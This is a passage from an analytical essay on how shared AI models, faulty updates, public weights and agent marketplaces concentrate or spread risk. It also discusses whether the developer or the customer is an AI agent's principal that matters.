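A shared model also has one owner, who can correct it for everybody at once. When OpenAI withdrew its change to GPT-4o, users didn't have to do anything. The owner can also limit what the model will help with, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, or close a user's account. Nobody could do these things if 100,000 hobbyists had each built their own model.

The provider is also better placed than any one customer to notice a fault. A hobbyist whose agent fails on one day in a thousand would see a failure about once every three years and might think it bad luck. A provider whose customers run 100,000 such agents would see about 100 failures a day, which would help it find the cause. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination by one shared algorithm is easier to detect than discrimination that arises from many algorithms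 interacting.

Correcting a faulty update helps more the sooner it happens. Suppose that an update raises an agent's daily chance of failure from 0.1% to 1%. In a week, the time OpenAI took to correct GPT-4o, 100,000 agents would fail about 7,000 times instead of 700. A week is quick for small mistakes but far too slow if the failures are irreversible or if agents all sell at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper with invented numbers, concludes that detecting and reversing errors reduces the risk specific to each agent, but that only prevention lowers the risk they share.

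The owner may also miss the damage an agent does, because it often sees only the text that the agent sends to the model. A user can hide more by splitting the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Cutting off a model is also risky, because everyone who depends on it has to change at once. Trout and colleagues list the withdrawal of a popular model among the events that could cause losses for many businesses at the same time.

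Once a model's weights are public, its owner cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Public weights are safer in one respect, because a faulty update cannot reach every user overnight. They might also encourage variety, since anyone can adapt a public model, but adapted versions keep much of the original. Kim and colleagues found that two versions of Meta's Llama with the same base model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

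Networks and shops for agents are points of control too. The shutdown of Moltbook silenced every agent there, whatever model it ran on. ClawHub could have removed the malicious skills, but most were still available when the researcher reported on them, and OpenClaw's creator told the researcher he had too much to do. This kind of control depends on an operator who is willing to use it, and the shop, like the agents, may be run by a hobbyist.

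### Whether the developer is the principal that matters

In the ordinary sense, the principal of an AI agent is the customer who uses it, not the developer. An agent that books a hobbyist's train is acting for the hobbyist. Anthropic or OpenAI didn't choose the journey and doesn't know the reason for it. If he tells the agent to harass a neighbour, the purpose is his, so his resources are the ones to consider when judging the agent's reach.

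A fault in the model is different, because the hobbyist did not choose it and usually cannot see it. The developer's decisions then determine how all the agents behave, much as an administrator's settings do inside a firm. If 100,000 hobbyists had each given an agent access to $1,000, one bad update would put $100 million at risk. The resource argument would still be correct about each hobbyist, but it would not apply to the update, which would reach everything the customers had handed over even if the developer owned none of it.

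A developer has more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist, which restores some of the reassurance that large principals offered earlier. But it is harder to hold the developer liable when the harm is a few dollars each from millions of people. Insurance does not currently make up for this. Trout and colleagues report that insurers are keeping their limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding some events that would hit many customers at once, such as a large failure at a model provider. With a downloadable model, there may be no large party to hold responsible, because the developer has given up control and the people running the copies are still small.
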